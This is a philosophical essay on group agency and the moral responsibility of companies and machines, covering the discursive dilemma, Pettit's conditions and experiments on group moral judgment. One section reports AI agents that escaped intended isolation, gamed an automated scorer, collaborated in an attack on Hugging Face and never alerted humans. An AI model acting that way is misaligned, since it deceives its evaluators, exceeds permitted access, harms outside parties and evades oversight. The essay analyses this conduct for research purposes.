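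In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), Ludwig points out that an orchestra, or two people using a two-man saw, can do things that are not sums of separate contributions, yet nobody infers an extra musician or sawyer. Theiner and colleagues do not claim that such a failure of aggregativity is enough for group cognition. They also rely on a parity principle, which holds that a group's process is cognitive if people would accept the same process as cognitive in someone's head.

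Ludwig argues that this principle is either false or useless. If "the same process" means only the same inputs and outputs, the principle assumes that what happens in between is irrelevant to cognition, which is a crude form of behaviourism. If the steps in between matter, imagining them inside a head doesn't help decide whether they are cognitive. For example, a board and a sole owner might read the same engineering report and make the same decision. The owner considers the danger and the safeguard together, but on the board different members may consider each one. The principle was supposed to help decide whether the board as a whole, and not just its members, thinks about the problem.

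Theiner and colleagues place the burden of proof on anyone who denies in advance that cognition can exist at more than one level of organisation. That seems fair, but the burden doesn't fall on Ludwig, who accepts that a group could in principle have a mind and argues only that these examples don't reveal one.

### Individualist objections

Members usually design the procedure, and they can manipulate it. List and Pettit acknowledge that no independent mark distinguishes premises from conclusions, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Whoever decides what the board votes on may therefore decide the result. Directors can also vote dishonestly. If B wants to stop the safeguard, B can deny that the danger is serious, and the board will then reject both that premise and the conclusion. A critic might say that the group's supposed judgment is just the outcome of its members'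 plans.

But the board's judgments can still differ from its members' judgments when a member manipulates the vote. After B's false vote, the board's official view is that the danger is not serious, although a majority, A and B, believe that it is. Influence alone also doesn't make a judgment someone else's, since parents and teachers shape how everyone reaches judgments. The objection is much stronger if one person can decide the result at will. If a chair rewrites the agenda whenever it leads to a conclusion the chair dislikes, the board's judgments are really the chair's. To test for this, an investigator could look for cases in which the procedure produced a result that the most powerful members disliked, and check whether the company acted on it.

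Ludwig's main objection is about what sentences about groups mean. "We lifted the piano" has two readings, which differ only in the order of "each" and "there is":

- Separately: for each of us, there is a lifting of the piano of which that person is an agent.
- Together: there is a lifting of the piano of which each of us is an agent.

Neither reading mentions any agent besides the people who lifted the piano. Ludwig treats "we solved the crossword puzzle" in the same way. His argument addresses claims about group problem solving and doesn't focus on the discursive dilemma, but one can extend it to the board. "The board decided to install the safeguard" would mean that there was a decision to which each director contributed by voting, including B and C, who opposed it. Ludwig's kind of paraphrase therefore survives the dilemma, although Quinton's does not.

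Defenders of group judgment can reply that such a paraphrase leaves out what different ways of reaching the decision have in common. Under the premise-based rule, 16 of the 64 possible combinations of the directors' views lead to "install". A supplier who knows only the verdict can predict that the company will place an order, and learning which of the 16 occurred would not improve the prediction. This is a version of List's argument that some explanations need group agents. Ludwig answers similar claims by arguing that the members' knowledge and interactions fully explain the result, so a group thinker is redundant. He seems to be right about a single vote by three people, but that is harder to say about a company whose commitments outlast the people who made them.

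Another objection, from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, is that only individuals originate acts. Axeman names him among French's challengers in a doctoral thesis on corporate responsibility. Velasquez argued that people originate an act by forming an intention and carrying it out with a body they directly control. A company has no such body. Every corporate act begins with the movements of human beings, so on this view only they can be morally responsible for it. Redescribing a manager's signature as the company's order does not answer the objection, because the signature still came from the manager.

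A better reply distinguishes the person who makes a movement from whatever determines whether it happens. The clerk who orders the safeguard moves her own hand, but she would not have placed the order if the board had decided the other way, and two of the three directors, B and C, didn't want her to place it. Velasquez could answer that every vote was some director's own act, and that B and C knowingly took part in a procedure that might go against them. The two sides disagree about whether originating an act requires direct control of a body or only control over whether the act takes place.

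If Velasquez is right, a company cannot have any moral responsibility beyond that of the people involved. French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane held that companies sometimes do. Garrett (1989) calls their view the thesis of "unredistributable" corporate moral responsibility, meaning responsibility that nobody could divide among individuals even in principle.

### Which group makes the judgment

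Someone can accept that groups make judgments and still doubt that large companies do. At Volkswagen, engineers directed by managers developed devices that made diesel cars appear cleaner in official emissions tests than they were. Most employees did other work, such as installing windscreens or cleaning floors, and knew nothing about the scheme.

Some sceptics argue that cases like the discursive dilemma show at most that smaller groups within a company, such as its senior management, are agents. If the company is just its management, blaming the company adds nothing to blaming management. If the company includes all its employees, something has to connect them to the decision. The sceptics compare the employees to the crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. When the pirates agree to turn south, they may form a group that turned the ship, but the crew members scrubbing the deck do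 not belong to that group.

Pettit answers that the other members of a company give its leaders the authority to speak for it, and commit to living up to what the leaders say. The sceptics reply that an electrician agrees to do electrical work for a wage and has no reason to promise anything more, let alone to support a fraud that managers hid from her. This is a convincing objection to the claim that the whole workforce deceived the regulators.

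But even if only the management is an agent, blaming it as a group may differ from blaming each manager. The board is itself a small group, and its judgment differs from that of two of its three directors. The group that makes a judgment may also not be any fixed set of people. Suppose the board resolves in January that the danger is serious and in June that the safeguard would work, and all three directors leave by September. If their successors treat both resolutions as binding and buy the safeguard, the company acts on a conclusion that most of the old directors rejected and that none of the new ones has to believe.

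In that case, "the company judged that it ought to install the safeguard" doesn't just report what the managers of the day think. A sceptic could say that it refers to files that successive managers choose to obey. That description would fit a company that followed its old resolutions mechanically, but it would fit less well if the company regularly checked its resolutions against new evidence, noticed when they conflicted, and revised them for reasons it could state.

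## Experiments on moral judgment in groups of people and of AI systems

A voting rule can commit a board to a judgment that most of its members reject, even if they never speak to one another. But most groups talk before they decide, and psychologists have tested whether talking changes their moral judgments. Researchers have recently run similar experiments on groups of language models.

### What separate individuals would have decided

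An experiment on group judgment needs a prediction of what the same people would have decided without interacting. Suppose three people consider whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect others, and each, asked alone, says yes with probability 0.6. If they vote without talking, all three say yes with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority says yes with probability 0.648. Majority voting alone would therefore explain a finding that 60 per cent of individuals and 65 per cent of groups accept the breach. Only a departure from 0.648 would be evidence that discussion made the groups more or less permissive.

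When people vote independently, majority voting exaggerates whichever answer is already ahead. If three people each say yes with probability 0.4, a majority says yes with probability 0.352. If each says yes with probability 0.6, the majority figure is 0.648. This baseline also depends on how much the members differ. Individual probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 also average 0.6, but they give a majority for yes with probability 0.666. If three people always answer alike, the figure stays at 0.6. This case matters for AI systems because copies of one model tend to give similar answers.

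Aggregation may explain some results that look like collective wisdom. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found that the combined answers of several language models (an ensemble) approximate human consensus better than the answers of single models do. This can happen without the models exchanging answers. If three models each match the human consensus in 70 per cent of cases and make their errors independently, a majority of them will match it in 78.4 per cent.

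Asking the members privately again after the discussion also helps. If their private answers have shifted with the group's, the discussion may simply have persuaded them. If their answers haven't changed, the group has accepted something that its members may not believe individually.

### Groups of people

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, found that small groups that had to agree on moral dilemmas were more utilitarian than individuals, meaning that they were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. The groups met face to face in one experiment and online in the other. The study is also a chapter of Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), which compares the groups' judgments with the statistical aggregate of individual judgments.

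Discussion did not change what people thought privately. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami infer that members went along with a group judgment they did not necessarily share. But conformity explains only why people gave way, not why the groups moved in the utilitarian direction. The researchers attribute that direction to reduced stress, since sharing a decision may make it less upsetting to approve of harming someone. Groups were less stressed than individuals after responding to the dilemmas, but simply reaching an agreement might also have calmed people, so the difference doesn't prove this explanation.

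Other researchers have suggested that groups reason more carefully, or that feeling connected to one another makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for many. These explanations are hard to tell apart because an ordinary dilemma mixes several attitudes. Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a lot about the outcome, care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer acting to doing nothing.

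The CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction by varying the dilemma. In one version, a doctor could give patients a risky drug that would save more people than it killed, and in another the drug would kill more than it saved. Someone sensitive to consequences will answer the two versions differently. Other versions change whether a moral rule forbids or requires the act, which reveals sensitivity to norms. Someone who refuses to act in every version has a general preference for inaction. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used this kind of modelling and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction. The norms result fits poorly with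 the idea that being in a group makes people feel freer to break rules, which would predict less sensitivity to norms.

Two preregistered studies cast doubt on the claim that groups shift towards utilitarian judgments. In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar had participants judge ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. They rated how acceptable the utilitarian and rule-following options were and how far morality required each. Groups found both options more acceptable and less strongly required, rather than moving towards the utilitarian one, as one would expect from people looking for a compromise they could all accept. Researchers who measured only how acceptable the utilitarian option was would have found an increase and might have called it a utilitarian shift.

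That reading cannot account for the CNI result, because a group that found everything more acceptable would approve of more acts in every version, which would look like a weaker preference for inaction, not greater sensitivity to consequences. Germar also found that groups moved towards their own majority's opinion and that, contrary to the 2022 study, people's later private judgments changed. If groups tend to amplify the majority view, they could shift towards the utilitarian answer on dilemmas where most people already lean that way, and away from it on dilemmas where most people lean against it. The human evidence shows that groups often judge differently from individuals, but the direction of the difference is unsettled.

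### Groups of language models

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment to six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. In the solo condition, a model judged each dilemma by itself. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. In every round, each copy rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7, then rated it once more in a private reflection at the end.

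Groups gave higher ratings than solo models in dilemmas where the harm was "personal", but not where it was "impersonal". In one pair of dilemmas, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect other people with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop it. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that ends the patient's life in the impersonal one. For personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by an estimated 1.8 (0.594 in log-odds). If half of the solo ratings on a dilemma were 5 or higher, about 64 per cent of the group ratings would be. The shift was largest for Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups larger than two.

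Vote-counting cannot produce this result, because the researchers compared the ratings of individual copies and didn't combine them into a single verdict. But a copy in a group also reads and writes far more text before its final rating, so the shift might come from longer reflection instead of interaction. Further experiments by Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues count against this explanation. Pairs of different models also held a discussion, but their ratings shifted in the opposite direction (−0.30, compared with +0.29 for pairs of the same model). Mixing models doesn't always reverse the shift, because pairs of models of different sizes showed a large shift in the utilitarian direction (+1.40).

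They also instructed some copies to reason deontologically, giving moral duties priority over outcomes, and others to reason as utilitarians. Pairs of deontologists became more utilitarian as they talked, whereas mixed pairs became less utilitarian. Unlike Germar's human groups, which moved towards their majority, the paired deontologists moved away from the view they shared. One possible explanation is that the instructions had less effect as the conversations went on. If the model's usual position lies between the two assigned positions, deontological pairs would become more utilitarian as they returned to it, and mixed pairs could become less so.

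The researchers concluded that the models' shift has a different mechanism from the human one, using "mechanism" to mean a pattern in the answers rather than a process inside the model. When they pooled all six models, the CNI dilemmas gave a pattern like the human one, though it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The differences appeared between individual models, and the evidence for them is weaker. An early version of the paper describes GPT-4.1 as a mostly rule-following model whose groups override rules when the benefit is large, while the later conference poster describes it as an impartial utilitarian. The early version also reports that groups showed more impartial concern for everyone, but its table gives negative estimates for five of the six models. It seems safe to say that the models differ, but not to assign each one a settled moral style.

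In this study, discussion changed the copies' own ratings, whereas the group in the 2022 human experiment reached a judgment that its members did not necessarily hold. This result is a reason not to rely on tests of single models when several will work together, but it doesn't show that the group of copies has a judgment of its own.

### About 1,200 agents and one attack

A much larger group of language models formed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs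 these events from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They aimed to make an automated scorer pass them anyway, and they shared what they learned about it. One agent began acting as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The agents also developed rules for shared work, including named owners, holds and vetoes. In one case the owner of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and acted when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. At other times the rules were little more than a formality, as when one agent invited vetoes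 on a risky proposal and gave the others about 40 seconds to reply.

METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing solutions. It used AI programs to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five had a direct assignment or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. It also warns that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis and was one of the two models involved in the attack, may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

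Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and one refused to take part. Such doubts rarely stopped the others, and one agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that only a few agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

### A group agent or many copies

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, which alone could explain much of their agreement. If one copy joins in when it learns of a promising method, hundreds of others with the same training and aim will probably do so too. Over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, but their decisions were not independent. Some of the conventions also seem to have arisen repeatedly from the same disposition. For example, two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes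 separately, about five hours apart.

Similar training doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some copies coordinated while others carried out experiments. An early organiser passed its notes to a newer agent with more time left, which took over and expanded the work. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended. An isolated agent would gain nothing from doing this. The messages clearly changed what the agents did, but METR's transcripts aren't enough to tell how much, because they cover only agents that used the board. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with copies that had the same tasks but no way to communicate.

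A policy that the group maintained against its members' own aims would be a better sign of group agency than a large effect of communication or a common aim. Neither of those would make the 1,200 agents a group agent, and List's striking workers have a common aim without being one. The closest cases are agents that agreed to risky experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. One had most of its time left and hesitated, and others urged it to go ahead. But it agreed partly because it judged that it would probably fail anyway, so its own calculation explains much of its decision. The smaller teams, which have owners and vetoes, are more plausibly group agents than the whole crowd.

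The teams' rules also produced something close to a moral judgment. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It noted in its reasoning that the email might count as social engineering, then asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The group may have been applying a standard to one of its members, or one copy may have accepted an objection that it had already partly raised itself.

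## Conditions for holding a company or a machine responsible

An AI agent that abandons a plan when a teammate objects has responded to something like a moral standard, but this does not settle whether anyone could have blamed it for going ahead. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit proposed conditions for settling such questions and used them to argue that companies can be responsible for what they do.

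### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- Value relevance: the agent is autonomous and faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- Value judgment: the agent has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge which options are better.
- Value sensitivity: the agent has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgment.

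Each condition is called necessary because blame stops making sense without it. Suppose a pharmacist hands a customer a box of tablets. If she took the left of two identical boxes, nobody can praise or blame her for that choice. If the manufacturer put the wrong drug in the box, the customer may be poisoned, but the pharmacist had no evidence that handing it over was dangerous. If a robber makes her hand it over at gunpoint, she may know that it is wrong but has too little control for anyone to blame her fully.

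Whether the conditions are also sufficient is harder to settle. List argues that a similar set of conditions is necessary but only assumes that together they are sufficient. Someone who thinks a responsible agent must also have feelings, or a certain kind of history, will reject that assumption.

Pettit, in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, describes the same capacities from the blamer's position. A customer who blames a pharmacist for a careless mistake assumes that she shares the relevant values and will understand the charge. He also assumes that she could have acted on those values, so the failure was hers. If she accepts both assumptions and makes no excuse, she takes responsibility for the mistake.

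A condition can fail completely or only in part. A toddler who swaps the labels on two bottles cannot make the relevant judgment at all and is exempt from blame. A pharmacist at the end of a double shift can make it with difficulty and has a partial excuse. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, explains the difference by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A tennis player who is miles from any court cannot serve right now, but still has the general ability to serve. An agent that lacks only the specific ability to act well on one occasion has an excuse, while one that lacks the general ability is exempt. People stop resenting an exempt agent and start thinking about how to manage, control or train it.

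Holding a company responsible means asking first whether it is the kind of thing that can be responsible, and then whether it is responsible for a particular harm.

### The sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge for Dover on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, and the sea flooded the car deck. The British government's page on the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives 193 deaths, five more than the official investigation had confirmed when it reported that September. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from there and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had earlier asked the company to fit lights on the bridge to show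 whether the doors were closed, and managers had refused. The inquiry based its finding of sloppiness at every level of the company on this kind of evidence.

Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company, by then called P&O European Ferries, argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter, but the court rejected this argument. The trial collapsed in 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge ruled there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including the captain. The prosecution then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

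List says that the ferry company "was not considered a locus of responsibility". That is slightly too strong, since the court had accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But the law then required prosecutors to find a senior individual who was guilty and whose guilt would count as the company's. They could not add together many people's failures, so the sloppiness of the organisation had little bearing on the verdict. The acquittals therefore don't show that the company failed to meet Pettit's conditions, which the court never applied, or that the individuals were morally blameless.

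Value relevance is the easiest condition to apply. The company had to choose whether to fit the lights and what to require of crews before a ship sailed, and passengers' lives depended on both choices. An investigator examining the company's own conduct would start with these decisions rather than the events on board that evening.

The value-judgment condition requires only that the company was able to judge the existing arrangements dangerous. If it required the company to have actually made that judgment, thoughtless agents would always escape blame. The captains' requests are good evidence of this ability, because they alerted managers who had the authority to deal with the danger. The case would be harder if the requests had never left the ships. The company might then say that it lacked the evidence, and the question would be whether it should have had a better way of collecting warnings.

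Value sensitivity requires that a judgment in favour of safer arrangements could have changed what happened on the ships. The company could buy equipment, rewrite its standing orders and discipline people who ignored them, so it seems to have had control over this. Sceptics such as Velasquez will say that individuals had the control. Pettit answers by comparing the company to water boiling in a sealed flask. If the flask cracks, one molecule may trigger the crack, but the temperature of the water makes it almost certain that some molecule will. In the same way, a company can arrange its work so that sooner or later some tired crew will sail with the doors open.

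The comparison with boiling water shows that there can be a cause at the level of the whole as well as one at the level of a part. Water doesn't choose its temperature, so the comparison doesn't show that the company's arrangements came from anything like a choice. Showing that requires evidence of how the company handled reasons.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to choose differently when the reasons differ. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that led to an act, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask how the same process would have worked in other circumstances. They set different standards for the two parts of responsiveness, receptivity (recognising reasons) and reactivity (acting on them).

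Receptivity has to be regular, meaning that the agent must recognise a range of reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an outsider could understand. A manufacturer that treated ten injuries as a reason to withdraw a product, but not twenty, would fail this test. Reactivity can be much weaker. The agent only has to act differently, for a sufficient reason, in at least one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza argue that someone who can react to one reason can react to others, so a person who ignores most good reasons may just be weak-willed. They add that the process must be the agent's own, which requires the agent to have come to see itself as a fair target for praise and blame.

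Their account doesn't require the agent to have been free to do otherwise on the occasion itself. Suppose a regulator would have forced the company to recall its faulty heater a day later anyway. The company couldn't have kept the heater on sale, but it still deserves credit for recalling it for its customers' sake. List leaves open whether responsibility requires alternatives and says only that it requires some suitable form of control.

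An investigator can look for receptivity in a company's records, for example by picking a dozen hazards that the company now admits to and finding out who first noticed each one, where the report went and whether anyone with authority replied. De Haan points out that a low-ranking employee may be the one who notices that the company is about to do wrong, and that the company can take that into account only if there is some way to pass it up the chain of command.

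Reactivity appears in what the company does next. A revised policy is some evidence, but only if later decisions follow it. Better evidence comes from pairs of decisions in which the costs are the same but the moral facts differ. Suppose that guards for two machines cost the same, but one machine is far more likely to injure its operator. A company that buys only the guard for the more dangerous machine may be responding to the danger or to the risk of lawsuits. If it makes the same choice at a factory in a country where injured workers cannot sue, lawsuits do not explain that choice, though the investigator would still have to rule out worries about publicity or lost production.

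Within days of the sinking, the Herald's owners fitted warning lights to other ships in the fleet. On Fischer and Ravizza's account this counts against the company. If it could react to a disaster, it could have reacted to the captains' requests, and its earlier refusals look like a failure to use a capacity it had. (The public outcry might explain the new lights just as well, in which case they are not evidence of moral reactivity.)

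On de Haan's account, having an ability means succeeding reliably, so the same record may lead to a different verdict. Someone who hits the bullseye once by luck doesn't have the ability to hit it. They have to hit it in a sufficient proportion of their attempts. A company that responds to danger only after a catastrophe may not meet that standard, and an agent without moral competence is exempt from blame. Awkwardly, this means that the worse a company's record is, the stronger its claim to be exempt. Weak reactivity avoids this problem but risks counting almost any organisation as responsive. De Haan requires competence "past a certain threshold", and it is hard to see how anyone could set that threshold from a company's records alone.

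### A company built only for profit

Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, argues that some groups have structures that help them to be rational but leave them without what moral agency requires. A firm whose charter, pay and voting rules all serve profit might be unable to give weight to anything else. It can form accurate beliefs, keep its plans consistent and pursue its goal efficiently, but it may consider the harm it does only as an expected legal cost, if at all.

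List and Pettit reply that the members of any group can make moral judgments in their own lives, so in principle they could propose such judgments for the group to consider. If the group's procedure then endorses one, by a vote or through an official with the authority to decide, the group has made a moral judgment. This seems right about companies in general, but it shows only that a company could be a moral agent. A particular firm may have rules that keep moral proposals off the agenda or prevent them from ever outweighing profit.

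Altner thinks the problem is more fundamental, because people also create companies as tools. They design a company for a purpose, and split it up, redesign it or close it if it stops serving that purpose. His own theory also requires that a group's actions make sense to the group in light of its identity, which comes partly from social practices outside the group. On this theory, different forms of corporate governance can support or undermine a company's capacity to act autonomously. The theory also has to distinguish what a company does from what rogue members do after taking it over for their own ends.

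An investigator can use the objection as a test without accepting that theory. They could look for occasions when somebody raised a moral consideration against a profitable plan, and check whether the company's rules allowed that consideration to prevail. If the rules never allow this, the company probably fails the value-sensitivity condition, and the blame has to fall on the people who built it that way or keep it that way.

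### Guilt without feelings

Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone a few weeks after launch. Altner quotes a letter, signed by the executive Gregory Lee and published in three American newspapers, that said "we are truly sorry" for falling short on safety and quality. Lee may never have worked on the phone, so the letter makes most sense as an apology from Samsung. But Samsung has no feelings, so it is unclear what the apology expressed.

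The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall argues that companies cannot be blameworthy because they cannot feel guilt. Her argument draws on a view of blame that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that people hold one another responsible through emotions such as resentment, indignation and guilt. These emotions express how much people care about each other's good or ill will. On this view, people who blame a wrongdoer are calling on them to feel guilt for what they did. If a company can't do that, Sepinwall thinks, blaming it is a mistake, even if there are good reasons to fine it.

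Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that a company can have states that function like guilt and indignation. A guilty person recognises that she did wrong, keeps thinking about it, and is disposed to apologise, make amends and change. A company can recognise its wrongdoing in an official finding, keep the matter on its agenda, compensate its victims and rewrite the policy that led to the harm. It can also show something like indignation, for instance by protesting to a supplier that uses child labour and ending a contract it would have liked to keep. On their view, these states give a company what it needs to take part in moral relationships, whether or not it feels anything.

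The two sides agree about nearly everything a company can do, but disagree about whether guilt matters because of its effects or because it is painful to feel. If the feeling is essential, phenomenal consciousness is a condition of responsibility. Even if it is not, corporate guilt is hard to detect. A company may apologize to protect its sales, so an apology in a newspaper advertisement is weak evidence of guilt. A company would give stronger evidence by looking for victims who did not know it had harmed them, or by reopening an old case when nobody outside was asking about it.

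### Groups that disable their own moral capacities

A company can lose the capacity for moral judgment much more easily than a person can, because the company's capacity depends on rules it can rewrite. Suppose a mining firm has an ethics committee that can block projects. The board finds the committee expensive, abolishes it, and forbids managers to raise anything except costs and output at meetings. A year later the firm poisons a river. De Haan calls this self-induced moral incapacity. If the firm was no longer a moral agent when it poisoned the river, it seems to be exempt from responsibility for doing so. That exemption would recreate the kind of responsibility gap that defenders of corporate responsibility wanted to close.

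List and Pettit considered groups whose procedures allow them to address only descriptive questions. They thought that few groups would restrict themselves like this, and that the law should require any group seeking incorporation to have procedures for making moral judgments. De Haan supports the legal requirement but doesn't think it answers the sceptic, because the restriction may serve a company's interests even if it is rare, and some societies will not have such a law.

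De Haan responds by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, as people do with a drunk driver who was in no state to make decisions at the time of the crash. The mining firm was a competent moral agent when it abolished the committee, and that decision was culpable. Nobody can properly hold the firm responsible while it lacks moral competence, but if it regains working moral procedures, it can then answer for the poisoned river. De Haan concludes that self-induced incapacity is less of a problem for companies than for individuals, because a group's structure can always be rebuilt, while a person with severe brain damage may never recover.

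This answers the case of a board that deliberately removes the firm's moral capacities. It works less well if those capacities are lost gradually over twenty years through staff cuts and small changes to forms, since there may be no single culpable decision to trace. It also depends on the firm surviving long enough to be repaired and remaining the same agent afterwards. If the owners wind up the mining firm and sell its equipment, only the people involved can still be held responsible for what happened to the river.

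### Responsibility and moral rights

Some critics of the idea of corporate responsibility argue that if a company is a moral agent, it must also have moral rights, so closing it down might be something like killing. Since that is hard to believe, they conclude that companies are not moral agents.

The argument needs the premise that every moral agent is also a moral patient, and Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out exceptions. Pettit's conditions don't support the premise either, since they concern only what an agent can judge and control. List argues, with qualifications, that accepting groups as responsible agents doesn't commit us to giving them rights of their own. In discussing AI, he allows companies and machines some limited rights. For example, a company that can be fined needs to be able to own money and should probably get a hearing first. The interests of employees, creditors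 and the public can justify such rights.

### Whether a machine could meet the conditions

Pettit's conditions don't mention a biological body, and List sees no conceptual reason why sophisticated robots could not meet them in future. He compares AI systems with companies. Both are distinct from any individual human, pursue goals and make decisions with serious consequences, and he suggests that group agency can even be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence. If a company can be responsible without a brain of its own, then a machine isn't ruled out for lacking one. For high-stakes uses, he wants regulators to require designers to build systems as moral agents, require somebody else to take on the liability, or both.

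For example, an ambulance dispatch system faces a value-relevant choice when it has to decide which caller gets the last ambulance. To meet the value-judgment condition, the system would have to be able to judge, say, that sending help later to poorer districts is unfair, and not just predict response times. To meet the value-sensitivity condition, it would have to be able to change its dispatches because of that judgment.

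The parallel between companies and machines is weaker for moral judgment. List and Pettit's argument that companies can make moral judgments starts from members who already make them. De Haan likewise holds that a group's ability to grasp moral reasons depends on its members' abilities. A dispatch system has no members, so the argument that works for companies gives no reason to think the system can judge anything to be unfair. List's parallel shows that being artificial does not disqualify a machine, but the machine would still need another source of moral judgment.

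Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in a 2019 paper that neither robots nor collectives can be morally responsible, because they are not autonomous. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present capacities. Mele imagines that brainwashers give an easy-going academic the values of a workaholic colleague overnight. The two now think and choose alike, but only the colleague lives by those values autonomously, because the brainwashing bypassed the victim's capacity to reflect on and revise her own values. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot is in a similar position even if it has every capacity that moral agency requires, because its makers engineered its goals.

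One reply is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that children gradually learn to question what their parents taught them, and so come to have a say in who they become. This answer suggests that a machine or company would need a history of examining and revising its own values to be responsible. Some companies seem to have such a history, since they outlive their founders and give up aims the founders cared about. It is also unclear whether a machine resembles the brainwashed academic, because the brainwashers overrode her existing values and capacity for reflection, and a newly built system had none to override.

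Zacharus Gudmunsen makes the narrower claim that no present system is both reasons-responsive and autonomous. In a 2024 paper he describes a "Moral Decision Machine" that responds to moral reasons as competently as people do, but only by deferring to others' judgments. He accepts that such a machine would be reasons-responsive but doubts that it could be a responsible moral agent, since the judgments it acts on are not authentically its own. A language model's moral answers also depend heavily on human text and on people's ratings of its replies. Without that influence, the model might be more independent, but there would be little reason to expect it to respond to moral reasons.

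People also learn morality from others, and de Haan allows that an agent can acquire moral knowledge from testimony. The difference between people and models may be one of degree. An adult who has always deferred to her priest could come to disagree with him about a new case and give her reasons. If a model regularly did the same, and its reasons did not just repeat someone else's argument, Gudmunsen's claim would be much harder to defend.

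The agents in the attack on Hugging Face often continued despite the doubts in their written reasoning. If those doubts reflect real recognition of reasons to stop, the agents were more receptive to reasons than reactive to them. But one agent dropped its plan to email a researcher after a teammate vetoed it. Under Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard, one such case could be enough for reactivity, provided the agent stopped because of the moral reason and not because its instructions or training made it defer to any veto.

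The table applies Pettit's conditions to four cases.

| | Value relevance | Value judgment | Value sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Met in part: it can do good or harm, but its autonomy is disputed | Not met: it has no concept of right or wrong | Not met: training changes what it does, but no moral judgment guides it |
| Chess program | Not met in ordinary play: no legal move is morally better than another | Not met: it ranks moves only by how well they serve winning | Not met: it has no moral judgment to act on |
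| Company | Its choices clearly matter morally, but its autonomy is disputed | Disputed: its procedures may produce moral judgments, or the judgments may belong only to its members | Disputed: it can change what its staff do, but a firm built only for profit may be unable to act on anything else |
| Current language-model agent | Its choices matter when it can act on the world, but its autonomy is disputed | Disputed: it can state moral judgments, perhaps only by deferring to people | Disputed: it sometimes drops a plan after a moral objection and sometimes carries on despite its own doubts |

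## Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Pettit's three conditions don't include consciousness, but many philosophers think that nothing could meet conditions like these without it. On their view, phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, is a criterion for moral agency. This view allows for moral acts that aren't conscious. A nurse who moves a hot drink away from a patient's elbow without thinking about it is still a moral agent while she does it. The dispute is about whether something that never experiences anything could be a moral agent.

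### The case for requiring consciousness

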